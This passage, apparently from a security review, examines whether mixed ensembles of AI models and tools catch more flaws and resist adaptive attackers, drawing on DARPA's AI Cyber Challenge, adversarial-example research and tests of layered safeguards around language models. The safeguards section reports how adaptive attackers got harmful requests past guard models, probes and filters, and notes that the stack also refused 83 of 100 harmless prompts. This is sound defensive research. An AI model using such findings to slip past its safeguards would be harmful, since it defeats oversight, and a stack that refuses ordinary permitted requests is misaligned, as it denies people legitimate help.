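The same models then answered ten unrelated sets of test questions. Pairs whose writing differed more in arrangement were less likely to give the same wrong answers. The average excess of shared wrong answers over chance fell from 0.167 in the most similar fifth of pairs to 0.086 in the most different fifth, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Differences in meaning, which researchers measure more often, showed no such pattern. The excess was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart. Without the correction for characters,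 pairs with a greater compression distance were slightly more likely to give the same wrong answers.

The baseline in this study partly addresses Jo's objection. For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to the same question coincide, which accounts for tempting wrong answers. It does not fully account for questions that are hard for both models, so similarity may not explain all of the 0.086 excess. But that problem affects every pair, so it does not easily explain why pairs with different writing did better.

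The relationship is consistent but weak. After Tieman and Markou controlled for the models' accuracy and for differences in meaning, the rank correlation between writing distance and shared errors was −0.216. It was negative in all ten sets of questions but accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in rank. They did not build any ensembles, so they do not know whether choosing models by writing distance would improve one. For now, the method could help a buyer with many candidates draw up a shortlist for direct testing.

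## Do mixed sets of security tools and models catch more in practice?

Mixed sets of security tools usually catch more than their best single tool, though far less than they would if the tools failed independently. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a large public test of AI systems that find and fix software flaws, the clearest gain came from combining different methods. There is less evidence that adding a second AI model helps much, partly because a fair test would have to compare it with running the first model again.

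### Several antivirus engines

*CloudAV* (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, 2008) was an early test of combining antivirus products. It moved scanning from individual computers to a central service, which ran ten antivirus engines and two behavioural detectors on each file. The combination detected 98% of 7,220 malicious files collected over a year, and its coverage of recent threats was 35% better than a single engine's. An engine took 48 days on average to recognise a new threat, so combining engines helps partly because the set can detect a threat as soon as any one of them recognises it.

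*An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009) tested 32 engines on 1,599 malicious files collected by honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attacks. Pairing two engines significantly improved detection. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) used the same data to study larger sets of engines. Because every file was malicious, the data can't be used to measure false alarms, which take more work to check for a suspicious file than for a suspected software flaw.

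### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Of 42 teams, seven reached the final, where their systems had to find and fix flaws in open-source software for about 143 hours without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the systems' code and the competition's records. Several of these researchers belonged to the winning team or to other finalists, though the organisers also contributed to the paper.

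For the scored tasks, the organisers planted 63 flaws, most modelled on past ones, in 24 projects written in C or Java. In about half the cases, the system received a recent code change and had to find the flaw in it. In the rest, the flaw could be anywhere in the project. To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or misbehave.

All seven teams used fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. They differed in what they added to it. The table lists the finalists by final score. The flaw counts come from *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's own report, and the counts of correct patches are derived from the accuracy rates that Zhang's team published.

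| Team | Approach | Flaws found | Correct patches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Many methods at once, eight patching agents | 43 | 31 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | Fixed workflow with mid-priced models | 28 | 19 | 219.4 |
| Theori | AI agents that work through a list of suspected flaws | 34 | 20 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | Simple design, 23 ways of prompting models | 28 | 14 | 153.7 |
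| Shellphish | 53 components, the widest range of techniques | 28 | 11 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Mostly conventional fuzzing | 41 | 3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | Fuzzing, with several models for other tasks | 1 | 1 | 9.6 |

These counts probably include some real flaws that nobody had planted, since teams could score with those too.

### Atlantis and its simpler rivals

Team Atlanta built its system, Atlantis, on the principle that any technique that contributes something unique is worth including. For C programs, Atlantis ran three general-purpose fuzzers side by side, because each performs differently depending on a program's structure and input format. One component collected their useful inputs, removed duplicates and passed the rest back to every fuzzer. If one fuzzer got past a check on the file format, the others could continue from there. Language models also wrote small programs that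 generated new inputs.

The members of this kind of ensemble share partial results, unlike detectors that vote, so together they can reach code that none of them would have reached alone.

Tools in a mixed set can also repeat each other's work. According to Kim, Han and colleagues, the Atlantis module for all languages produced 76 of the proofs accepted for C programs and one duplicate, while the module that specialised in C produced 18 accepted proofs and 68 duplicates. The logs are incomplete, and credit probably depended on which module submitted first, so the split doesn't show what Atlantis would have missed if either module had been removed. But it suggests that the specialised module mostly found flaws that the system had already found.

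42-b3yond-6ug, one of the simplest systems, came closest to Atlantis, finding 41 flaws to Atlantis's 43. It relied on conventional fuzzing and used language models only for supporting jobs, such as writing the first inputs. It spent about $1,100 on model use, while Atlantis spent $29,400. Shellphish, which had the widest range of techniques, found 28 flaws.

The final scores are poor evidence for or against ensembles, because Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to how stable the systems were. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive at first, but scored little after the third and fourth of the seven phases. The likely trigger was a task that needed about a terabyte of disk space and was based on Wireshark, a network analysis program. After Lacrosse submitted over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, its scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its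 patching points because of a bug in the code that submitted patches.

Atlantis kept running throughout, although it silently failed on every task from one Java project. Its designers gave each task its own machines so that a crash on one task would not stop the others. A system with a single method could also benefit from this isolation. By contrast, Zhang's team thinks that coordinating 53 components made Shellphish's system less reliable and caused it to miss flaws that basic techniques could find.

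### What the seven systems found together

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that seven systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63. One of the systems, Atlantis, found at most 43, so the other six found at least 11 that it missed.

That is a substantial gain, but independent systems would have done far better. If the systems had missed planted flaws independently, each at the rate the table implies, the expected number missed by all seven would have been about 0.5. Removing a few unplanted flaws from each team's count would raise this to one or two, still well below nine.

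Some of the flaws that everyone missed were hard for language models in general. Two flaws in curl, a program for transferring data, could be reached only with input that had been encrypted or put through similar arithmetic. Models tend to get such calculations wrong unless they can use another tool for them.

Other flaws remained hidden because the teams used similar procedures. One part of PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, contained six flaws that made the program hang or run out of memory. Hangs leave few clues, so the systems struggled to tell one from another. The shallow flaws also kept stopping the program before the fuzzers could reach the deeper ones. A system could have patched the first flaw and continued, but no team tried this. An eighth system that used a different model but the same procedure would probably have got stuck in the same place.

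A small difference in procedure can also lead one team to a flaw that all the others miss. Only Trail of Bits found an integer overflow in dav1d, a video decoder. Atlantis missed it despite using many methods. Fuzzers depend on sanitizers, tools that stop a program when it makes a certain kind of error, and this flaw required one that checks arithmetic instead of the more usual one that checks memory.

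### Different methods or different models?

To find out how much the AI contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel on the same tasks. These triggered 34 of the 63 flaws. The competitors found 22 that the ordinary fuzzers could not, which the researchers credit mainly to language models. Their best evidence is that the Fuzzing Brain team's system, which was little more than parallel fuzzing and language models, found several of the 22.

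Fuzzers and models have different strengths. A fuzzer can try millions of inputs without analyzing why one works, but because it proceeds by trial and error, it struggles when an input has to satisfy several conditions at once before anything new happens. A model can read the code and write a valid spreadsheet or a PDF with an embedded form, or find text that becomes dangerous only after the program converts it to another encoding.

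But the AI systems added more when they were given the changed code. Those tasks contained only 30 of the 63 flaws, but 15 of the 22 that the systems added to what fuzzing could find. When a flaw could be anywhere in the project, they added seven out of 33. A company checking old code without knowing where to look should expect the smaller gain, at least from models like those used in 2025.

Adding the ordinary fuzzers to the seven AI systems would also have helped a little. If DARPA and Zhang's team counted flaws the same way, the AI systems found 32 of the fuzzers' 34 flaws, and adding the other two would have brought the combined total to 56. Those two were probably not difficult, since Zhang's team mostly blames practical problems when an AI system missed a flaw that fuzzing could find. For example, one flaw in systemd, a basic component of most Linux systems, crashed the program only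 on the second run, so systems that tested each input once discarded a correct answer.

The competition provides much less evidence about combining models. The seven systems came from separate teams but used many of the same models. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* lists each team's three most-used models, all of which came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4 was in the top three for four of the seven teams. Those two companies received about 94% of all spending on models. The differences in what the teams found are therefore probably due more to their tools and engineering than to their choice of model.

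Those models are now old. Zhang and colleagues expect that stronger ones, such as Claude Mythos Preview, will allow simpler designs, but still consider conventional tools useful because models hallucinate and give different answers from one run to the next.

#### Checking an alarm with a crash

The organisers also tested how well the systems recognised false alarms. They sent out 13 reports from static analysis, which examines code without running it, and five were wrong. 42-b3yond-6ug mainly asked a model for its judgement and answered all 13, ten of them correctly. Trail of Bits confirmed a report only if it had an input that crashed the program at the same place, and it gave just one answer, which was correct.

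Atlantis also relied on crashes but was less strict about matching them to reports, and two of its eight answers were wrong. A crash proves that a flaw exists, but not that it is the one reported. For a site that combines several tools, the stricter rule keeps false alarms low but leaves most reports unresolved.

### Why fixes are harder to combine

Patches are harder to verify than bugs, which a crash can confirm. A patch may stop the known attack but leave the underlying fault in place, or it may change what the program does for ordinary users. A defender who collects patches from several models therefore also needs a reliable way to pick the right one.

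Zhang and colleagues tested two patching agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval (one of the eight agents in Atlantis), under laboratory conditions. They ran each agent three times, pooled the results, and then checked the patches by hand.

| | MultiRetrieval | Claude Code | Either agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed all automatic tests | 57 | 53 | – |
| Of those, wrong on manual review | 26 | 20 | – |
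| Flaws correctly fixed, out of 63 | 31 | 33 | 36 |

Adding MultiRetrieval to Claude Code raised the number of correct fixes by only three. Both agents failed on 27 flaws. If their success rates had been the same but their failures independent, both would have failed on about 15 flaws, and they would have fixed about 48 between them.

Claude Code fixed 33 of the 63 flaws, or 52%, but a defender who saw only the two agents' lists of correct fixes could easily overestimate that share. Claude Code fixed 28 of the 31 flaws that MultiRetrieval fixed, or 90%. If the two agents were independent, this would suggest that Claude Code could fix 90% of all the flaws, and the usual estimate of the total, 31 × 33 / 28, would be about 37. The competitors fixed 16 flaws that neither agent could, which shows that many of the flaws the two agents missed were fixable.

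#### Choosing among patches

Atlantis ran its eight patching agents as an ensemble, a design also known as PatchIsland. The agents included fixed workflows, agents that searched the code freely, and two publicly available coding tools. Once any agent produced a patch that passed the checks, the others stopped.

This rule saves time, but it can leave much of the agents' variety unused. Suppose MultiRetrieval had always finished first and the laboratory's automatic tests had been the only checks. It produced a passing patch for 57 flaws, so the other seven agents would have had a chance at only the remaining six. Of those 57 patches, 26 were wrong, but the other agents could not have corrected them because the ensemble would already have accepted them.

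In the competition, about 84% of Atlantis's patches were correct, compared with 54% of MultiRetrieval's passing patches in the laboratory. Having eight agents may have helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because Atlantis also had more ways to reject bad patches. It tested each patch against further crashing inputs and asked a model whether the patch dealt with the cause. The two sets of flaws also differed, since Atlantis patched only flaws it had managed to trigger.

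Shellphish instead kept all the candidate patches, waited at least an hour, and ranked them by how many crashing inputs each one stopped. It also fuzzed each patched program for five minutes. All 11 of its patches were correct, though Zhang's team suspects this was partly because of which flaws it patched. This method is slower, but it lets a later patch replace an earlier one that only appeared to work.

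Pooling whole systems again helped more than pooling two agents. According to DARPA, the seven competitors together patched 43 of the planted flaws, and Atlantis produced at most 31 of those patches. Yet the laboratory agents fixed nine flaws that no competitor did, often because the competitors had never triggered the flaw or were too busy with other flaws. More agents would not have helped with one Wireshark flaw. MultiRetrieval could fix it in the laboratory, but Atlantis allowed 30 minutes per flaw and spent most of that time compiling the program.

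#### Two unique fixes from fourteen models

*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) is less encouraging. It tested 14 models on 56 flaws and found only two flaws that one model fixed and the other 13 did not. At first sight, a defender gains almost nothing from using several models.

But counting unique fixes understates the value of a mixed set, and more so as the number of models grows. If one model fixes flaws A and B, another fixes B and C, and a third fixes A and C, no fix is unique, yet each model alone misses one flaw and any two together fix all three. A better measure is how many flaws the whole set fixes compared with its best member. Claude Code and MultiRetrieval together fixed 36 flaws, while the better of the two fixed 33 alone.

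The task also differed. Each model had one attempt, whereas the competition's agents could search the project, compile it, run the tests and try again after a failure. With a single attempt and no tools, models probably succeed mainly on flaws with a familiar fix, such as a missing length check, which other models can also fix. Zhang's team saw a similar pattern in its laboratory tests, where the two agents fixed mostly textbook flaws. Agents can differ more on harder flaws, but only if at least one of them can fix those flaws. Combining weak models may add little because none of them can fix the harder flaws.

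### Another model or another try?

Language models give different answers each time, so running one model again also finds new flaws. If a model has a probability *p* of finding a certain flaw in one run, and its runs are independent, the chance that it finds the flaw in at least one of *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each run has a 30% chance of finding the flaw, three runs find it 66% of the time and six runs 88%. If the chance is zero, more runs won't help, and the defender needs a different model or method.

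A fair test of a second model therefore compares equal numbers of runs, such as three of model A plus three of model B against six of model A. Zhang's team pooled three runs of each agent, which reduces the effect of luck, but did not report what six runs of Claude Code would have achieved. More runs of Claude Code might have produced some of the three extra fixes from MultiRetrieval, so those three are an upper limit on what MultiRetrieval's differences added in that test. In the programming contests that Nogueira's team studied, mixed groups gained more from voting than repeated attempts by one model did, but finding flaws does not require a majority.

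The same question arises for companies that use several models on their own code. Palo Alto Networks' combined count of 75 bugs is a vendor's claim, and it doesn't show what the second supplier added. For that, the company would have to report how many bugs each model found that the other missed, how many both found, and how often it ran each one. It would also have to report how many findings its engineers confirmed, since some of the extra findings from a second model may be false.

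Repeating a method also has limits. 42-b3yond-6ug gave its patching agent 16 combinations of prompt content and temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Because of the submission bug, the competition provides little evidence of whether this worked. All 16 combinations also used the same agent design, so a fault in how that agent searched the code would have affected all of them.

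Nobody has yet tested the finalists' techniques one at a time under equal conditions. Zhang and colleagues ruled out such a study because of the cost of running the systems and the work of moving their parts to a common platform. OSS-CRS, a project at Georgia Tech, is building such a platform from the open-source versions of the systems. Software maintainers could use it to run several systems on the same code, and researchers could remove one component at a time to measure how many flaws the rest then miss.

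## Does a mixed ensemble hold against an attacker who adapts to it?

A mixed ensemble usually does not hold against an attacker who adapts to it. In most published tests, attackers who knew which defenses they faced and attacked them all together still got through, though they sometimes needed larger changes to the input. Ensembles do better against attackers who prepare on a different system, and special training can make such attacks fail much more often. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and, more recently, from safeguards around language models. The AI Cyber Challenge provides little evidence on this question, because nobody designed its flaws to escape the seven systems.

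### Why one altered input fools several models

An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a photo with changes too small for a person to see. The altered photo often fools other classifiers, including ones the attacker has never examined.

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains this with a theory from Ilyas and colleagues. Classifiers rely partly on features that people also use and partly on faint patterns that people can't see. These patterns help predict the labels in the training photos, so models learn them, but a tiny change to a photo can reverse them. Models trained separately on the same photos tend to learn similar patterns, and the same change then misleads all of them.

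Malware detectors could share weaknesses in the same way. Suppose two companies train detectors on the same collection of files, and most of the harmless files come from a few large software firms. Both detectors may learn to treat some incidental trait of those firms' files as a sign that a file is harmless, and a criminal who copies that trait into malware would get it past both.

Transfer also depends on decision boundaries, which separate the inputs that get one answer from those that get another. If two models have similar boundaries near a photo, a small change that crosses one boundary usually crosses the other. To find such a change, attackers use the model's gradient, which shows how each small change to the input would affect the model's error. Attackers who can't see the target's gradient can use the gradient of a model they trained themselves.

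### Training models to have different weaknesses

Several teams have tried to reduce transfer by training the members of an ensemble together and penalising them for being alike.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, wanted networks to agree on the right label but differ in which wrong labels they considered plausible. Suppose three networks each give a photo a 70% chance of showing a dog. One might divide the other 30% among car, frog and ship, while the others divide it among different labels. Training rewards

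α × (entropy of the average prediction) + β × log *D*

where α and β set the weight of each part, and *D* measures how different the networks' wrong-label probabilities are. For two networks, *D* = 1 − *c*², where *c* is 1 if they spread their doubts in the same proportions and 0 if they never consider the same wrong label. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong labels, since otherwise there would be nothing to vary.

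On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the ensemble trained this way mislabelled 6.56% of ordinary photos, compared with 6.78% after normal training, although each network did slightly worse alone. In one standard test, an attacker with full access to the networks could change each pixel by up to 1% of its range. The ensemble's accuracy was then 48.4%, compared with 23.4% after normal training. With changes of up to 2%, it was 30.4%, compared with 6.6%.

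Later tests were less favourable. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined the method, and Yang's team cites that work in describing such ensembles as still highly non-robust. One likely reason is that the training objective concerns the networks' uncertainty about ordinary photos, which may be a poor guide to how they respond to altered ones. The networks can also disagree and all be wrong, although Pang's team suggested treating such disagreement as a warning.

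DVERGE targets the weaknesses more directly. For each network, the training program makes slightly altered photos that isolate the faint patterns the network relies on, then trains the other networks to label those photos correctly. A network can therefore have weaknesses as long as the others don't share them.

Yang et al. compared this with Pang's method and with GAL, an earlier method that penalises networks whose gradients point the same way. The table gives the share of successful attacks on one network that also fooled another in the same ensemble of three.

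| Method | What training penalises | Transfer between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Pang's method | Considering the same wrong labels | 60–70% |
| GAL | Gradients that point the same way | Over 80% between two of the three |
| DVERGE | Being fooled by another network's weaknesses | 3–6% |

GAL's poor result has a geometric explanation in *TRS* (2021). Two jagged boundaries can run side by side while their individual segments point in different directions. The gradients then differ almost everywhere, but a small step across one boundary still tends to cross the other. Different gradients reliably keep boundaries apart only if the models are also smooth, meaning that their gradients change gradually from one input to the next. A model is β-smooth if

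|gradient at *x*₁ − gradient at *x*₂| ≤ β × |*x*₁ − *x*₂|

for all pairs of inputs, so a smaller β means a smoother model. *TRS* proves that smooth models with gradients at right angles have low transfer under certain conditions, and its training method penalises both similar gradients and a lack of smoothness. It reports that the resulting ensembles clearly outperformed six other kinds against eight attacks with full access to the models. But Pang's team had also reported large gains in tests of that sort, so a result from a method's own designers needs confirmation by someone trying to break it.

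#### Why low transfer is not enough

DVERGE nearly eliminated the transfer of attacks between networks in the ensemble, but Yang's team calls the ensemble's robustness against attackers with full access "still quite low". Low transfer means that an input altered to fool one network rarely fools the others, but an attacker who knows about all three networks can search for an alteration that fools them together.

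Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 possible changes to a photo fool the first network, 5% of those also fool the second, and 5% of the changes that fool both also fool the third. Then 25 changes fool all three networks, and the attacker needs to find only one of them.

Low transfer is more valuable when the networks protect different sites. With three equally common variants, the formula for an attack's reach across sites gives 77% of sites at 65% transfer and 37% at 5% transfer. Training for low transfer might therefore do more to stop an attack from spreading than to protect any one site, though none of these studies tested it on malware or intrusion detectors.

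Yang and colleagues also combined DVERGE with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against itself. Compared with adversarial training alone, the combination was more accurate on ordinary photos and more resistant to transferred attacks, but less resistant to attackers who had full access and made larger changes. A network of fixed size has limited capacity, so making it different from the others leaves less capacity for robustness.

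### Attacking all the defenses at once

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining several weak defenses produces a strong one. They attacked three combinations adaptively, with full knowledge of each, and defeated all of them.

Feature squeezing classifies the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the classifications differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy at telling attacked images from ordinary ones when the attacker didn't know about the defense. He et al. fooled it on every image they tried. On handwritten digits, the changes were 23% larger than those needed to beat colour reduction alone.

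Another ensemble combined one general classifier with up to 20 specialists, each trained on some of the ten digits. The attack again succeeded on every image, but it needed changes 81% larger than those needed to fool an ordinary classifier. All the classifiers that could recognise the target digit agreed on the wrong answer, so the ensemble reported the highest possible confidence.

The last combination joined three detectors designed by separate teams and raised an alarm if any one of them did. He and colleagues attacked each detector separately and found that the gaps between them were uneven.

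| Attack built against | Also fools Gong's detector | Also fools Metzen's | Also fools Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | – |

Gong's detector would stop 79% of the attacks built against Feinman's, but Feinman's would stop only 4% of those built against Gong's. The 79% protection is lost once the attacker knows about both detectors. An attack on these two and a third detector together succeeded with changes to the input about 60% larger than an unprotected classifier required, and people still could not see them.

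Having to make larger changes hinders an attacker only if something limits their size. With photos, a person might notice large changes. A malicious program has to keep working, but it doesn't have to look the same to anyone, so its author may be able to make much larger changes without any drawback.

*ATHENA* (2020) argues for much larger ensembles. It trains each classifier on images altered in a different way, then combines their answers. No set of two or three alterations worked against every attack, but with many different ones, some could work where others failed. This is plausible against a fixed collection of attacks, but He's result with up to 21 classifiers suggests that having many classifiers is not enough by itself against an adaptive attacker.

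### Three questions about layered safeguards

Companies often surround a language model with several safeguards against harmful requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven of them on 100 harmful goals, using attackers that knew about the defenses. One was a guard model, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers. Two probes checked the protected model's internal activity for signs of harm, and two filters checked for unusual text. An added instruction reminded the model to refuse, and an aggregator ran several slightly altered copies of each prompt and used the majority result.

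Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that people easily confuse three questions about such a set:

- Do two safeguards fail on the same input? Both have to judge an identical prompt. The formula for joint misses applies to this case.
- Can an attacker reach the same goals past each safeguard? Here the attacker may write a new prompt for each one, so only the goals are the same.
- What gets past the whole stack? The attacker works against all the safeguards together, as a real one would.

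Two safeguards can fail on the same goals but to different prompts. Suppose an attacker gets eight of ten goals past safeguard A, and the same eight past safeguard B with different wording. A might still block every prompt written for B, and B every prompt written for A. Neither result measures how many goals the attacker could reach with prompts written to pass both.

#### What the tests found

When all the safeguards were tested on the same 800 prompts, from attackers who had adapted to one safeguard or another, the guard model blocked 786, while the two filters and two probes blocked between 0 and 30 each. Safeguards that block nothing all fail on the same prompts, however different their designs, so a measure of an ensemble's diversity is meaningless until each member has been shown to block something.

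With no safeguard present, two independent runs of the same attack had a correlation of 0.62 on which goals were reachable. When the attacker could retarget, no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation than that.

The next table shows what got past the combined safeguards. The prediction includes only the goals that the attacker had reached against every safeguard in separate tests. With no safeguards, the attacker reached 74% of goals.

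| Safeguards | Best member alone | Predicted for the set | Measured for the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Both text filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| One probe and the added instruction | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| One text filter and the aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |

No pair of safeguards did better than its stronger member alone. Six safeguards together did somewhat better than the best of the six, but less than half as well as the separate tests had predicted. When the guard model was added, it provided nearly all the protection, and the other six made no measurable difference.

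Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the safeguards. For the pairs, chance variation between runs may explain most of the gap. Two runs of the attack with no safeguards each reached about 74% of goals, but not exactly the same ones. With a correlation of 0.62 between the runs, both would succeed on only about 67% of goals. Two layers that did nothing would therefore look 7 points safer than one, and the gaps for the pairs were 7 to 9 points. Either way, a company can't work out the strength of its stack by testing each safeguard separately.

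The seven safeguards together also refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, whereas the unprotected model refused eight. Testing each safeguard separately would have revealed only 60 of the 83 refusals, because the other 23 prompts got through every safeguard alone.

The 3% success rate against the guard model also depended on the attack. A second attack, which made about a thirtieth as many tries, reached 22% of its goals with no safeguards and 19% with the guard model. The added instruction cut this attack's success to 7%, although it had made no measurable difference to the first attack. A company that tested with only one of the two attacks could therefore misjudge which members of the ensemble it needed.

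These tests used small, older language models and single prompts rather than conversations. On a second model that refuses more readily, the full stack let nothing through in 300 attempts, but the guard model alone let through only about 1%. The other six together let through 6.3%, slightly more than the best of them alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed also cite other work from 2025 and 2026 in which adaptive attackers broke defenses that had looked robust, including a complete pipeline of safeguards. The newer evidence is consistent with He's on the main point, though neither study tested the large models that security companies now use.

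### When another member helps

For an ensemble that acts on any single alarm, the benefit of a new member is

(share of attacks the existing members let through) × (share of those that the new member blocks)

The second share is hard to measure. Defenders often measure it with a collection of old attacks, none of which were designed to get past the new member.

Suppose an ensemble misses 10% of attacks, and adding a new model that blocks 60% of those cuts the miss rate on the old attacks to 4%. If an attacker who knows about the new model can rework most of the newly blocked attacks so that 9% of all attacks get through, the new model lowers the miss rate by one percentage point instead of six. One of the probes in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study blocked 89% of unmodified harmful requests but none of those from an attacker who had adapted to it.

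A fair test therefore compares the attacker's success against the ensemble with and without the new member, with the attacker adapting and making the same effort each time. It also needs more than one kind of attack and several runs, since luck alone can shift the results by several percentage points. The guard model, when added to an unprotected model, would easily pass against the first attack because it cut that attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. It lowered the second attack's success rate by only three percentage points, which could be luck.

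Pang's and Yang's ensembles average their members' predictions, so an attacker can win by fooling some networks badly enough to outweigh the rest. Choosing members at random for each request would add uncertainty that these fixed ensembles lack.

### Checks that do not learn from examples

Ghanem argues that program analysers and formal proofs, which follow written rules, can restore independence for the classes of fault they cover. Ghanem's claim is not based on measurements, and it does not extend to every check that lacks a trained model.

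In He's tests, colour reduction and smoothing were fixed operations, but each passed its result to an ordinary classifier that the attacker could still fool. Smoothing did not force the attacker to make larger changes. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's text filters used only statistics about the prompt, with no model, and blocked almost no prompts on the first language model. It blocked 295 of 800 prompts on the second, including some that would have succeeded.

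These checks look for something that tends to accompany an attack, such as odd pixels or wording, which an attacker can avoid without giving up the attack. A check on something the attack needs is much harder to get around. For example, if a firewall blocks all connections from a database server to the internet, a thief can't send the data out that way, however harmless the traffic looks to an AI detector. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a crash served as a similar check on claimed flaws, because persuasive text could not replace an input that made the program fail.

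The attacker can still switch to something the rule doesn't cover, such as stealing the data through an employee's account. Ghanem recommends listing which classes of fault each fixed check covers and measuring joint failures separately for each class. A proof that a program never writes outside its memory may rule out buffer overflows, but it gives no protection against a stolen password. A check can also work perfectly but enforce the wrong rule. If the specification lets every employee read the customer database, a program that follows it will pass the check, even though a thief with one employee's login could read the database too.

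## Does randomizing models and configurations keep attackers out?

Randomizing an AI defender's models or settings rarely keeps out an attacker who knows the design and can keep trying. In theory, choosing randomly between two models can halve the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Most random defenses helped much less than that when researchers attacked them with suitable methods, and even the theoretical gain soon disappears if the attacker can retry. Randomization may do more to stop one attack from working at every site, if each site makes its own random choice and keeps it secret.

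### The argument for a coin flip

Suppose a site has two malware detectors, A and B. An attacker who knows both can alter a malicious file to get past either one, but no single version gets past both. If the site always uses A, the attacker sends the version that gets past A and always succeeds. If the site flips a coin to choose the detector for each file, either version succeeds only half the time.

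Running both detectors and acting on any alarm would stop every such attack, but it would also double the computing and raise more false alarms. The coin flip is for sites that want to run only one model per file.

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) develops the argument for image classifiers. It treats attack and defense as a game in which the attacker picks the best attack on the defender's classifier. If the defender retrains the classifier to resist that attack, a different attack becomes the best, so the two sides never settle on a fixed classifier and a fixed attack. The proof assumes that the attacker has at least a small reason not to alter images needlessly, such as the risk of detection.

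They also proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mix of it and a second one does better in the worst case. In their small example, an attacker can succeed on eight data points. Retraining the classifier prevents five of these attacks but makes four new ones possible, which leaves seven. With a half-and-half mix, two of the original eight attacks still always work. The other six work half the time, as do three new ones, so an average of 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 attacks succeed. This gain is small, and the theorem does not guarantee a larger one.

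Pinot's team assumed that only the defender randomizes. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) lets the attacker randomize too, and proves that an approximate equilibrium then always exists, in which neither side could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. So there is at least an approximately best random defense, but it may still often fail to stop attacks.

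### What happens on the second try

The 50% figure is for one attempt. If the site flips a new coin for each file, the attacker's chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.5^*n*, or 87.5% for three tries. The site could instead flip the coin once, during installation, and keep the result secret. The outcome then depends on whether the attacker has prepared one version of the file or both.

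| Tries | New coin flip for each file | One secret choice, attacker has one version | One secret choice, attacker has both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 50% | 100% |

An attacker who has both versions needs 1.5 tries on average if the defender secretly picks one and keeps it, and two if the defender picks again at random before each try. As with ASLR, picking again after every try at most doubles the average number of tries, however many options there are. But ASLR has at least tens of thousands of options, while a site with eight models has only eight.

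An attack spreads less when each site secretly picks one detector and keeps it than when sites pick at random for each file. Suppose a file can get past one of two detectors, and a criminal sends it three times to each of 1,000 sites. If the sites flip a coin to pick a detector each time a file arrives, the file gets into about 875 of them. If each site flipped the coin once and kept that detector, the file gets into about 500, and sending it again doesn't help.

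In both cases, the defender gains a lot by limiting how many times an attacker can try. A wrong guess against ASLR usually causes a crash, and a failed attack on a detector usually raises an alarm. A site that blocks the sender after the first alarm keeps the attacker's chance at 50%, at least until the attacker returns under another name.

### How much real classifiers gained

Pinot's team tested a mix of two image classifiers on CIFAR-10. One was adversarially trained and handled 80% of requests. The other, trained on attacks against the first, handled 20%. Under attack, the mix labelled 55% of photos correctly, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained classifier.

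Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the attack in this test was flawed. It targeted a kind of average of the two classifiers, and a change that works against the average may fool neither of them. A change that fools one classifier would succeed whenever the site picked that one. When they used an attack designed for random mixes, the mix was less robust than the single classifier.

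A calculation also casts doubt on the 55% accuracy. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) note that an attacker could always fool the second classifier. If the first was as robust as the single classifier in the comparison, an attacker could fool it on 58% of photos. By targeting the first classifier on those photos and the second on the rest, the attacker would succeed at least 0.8 × 58% + 0.2 × 42% = 55% of the time. The true accuracy of the mix could then not have been above 45%.

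The same paper gives the exact condition under which a random choice between two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each one. Let *s* be the share on which the attacker can fool either of them, but not both with the same change. Randomizing helps only if

*s* > |η₁ − η₂|

and the best mix is then always half and half, with a risk of

½ × (η₁ + η₂ − *s*)

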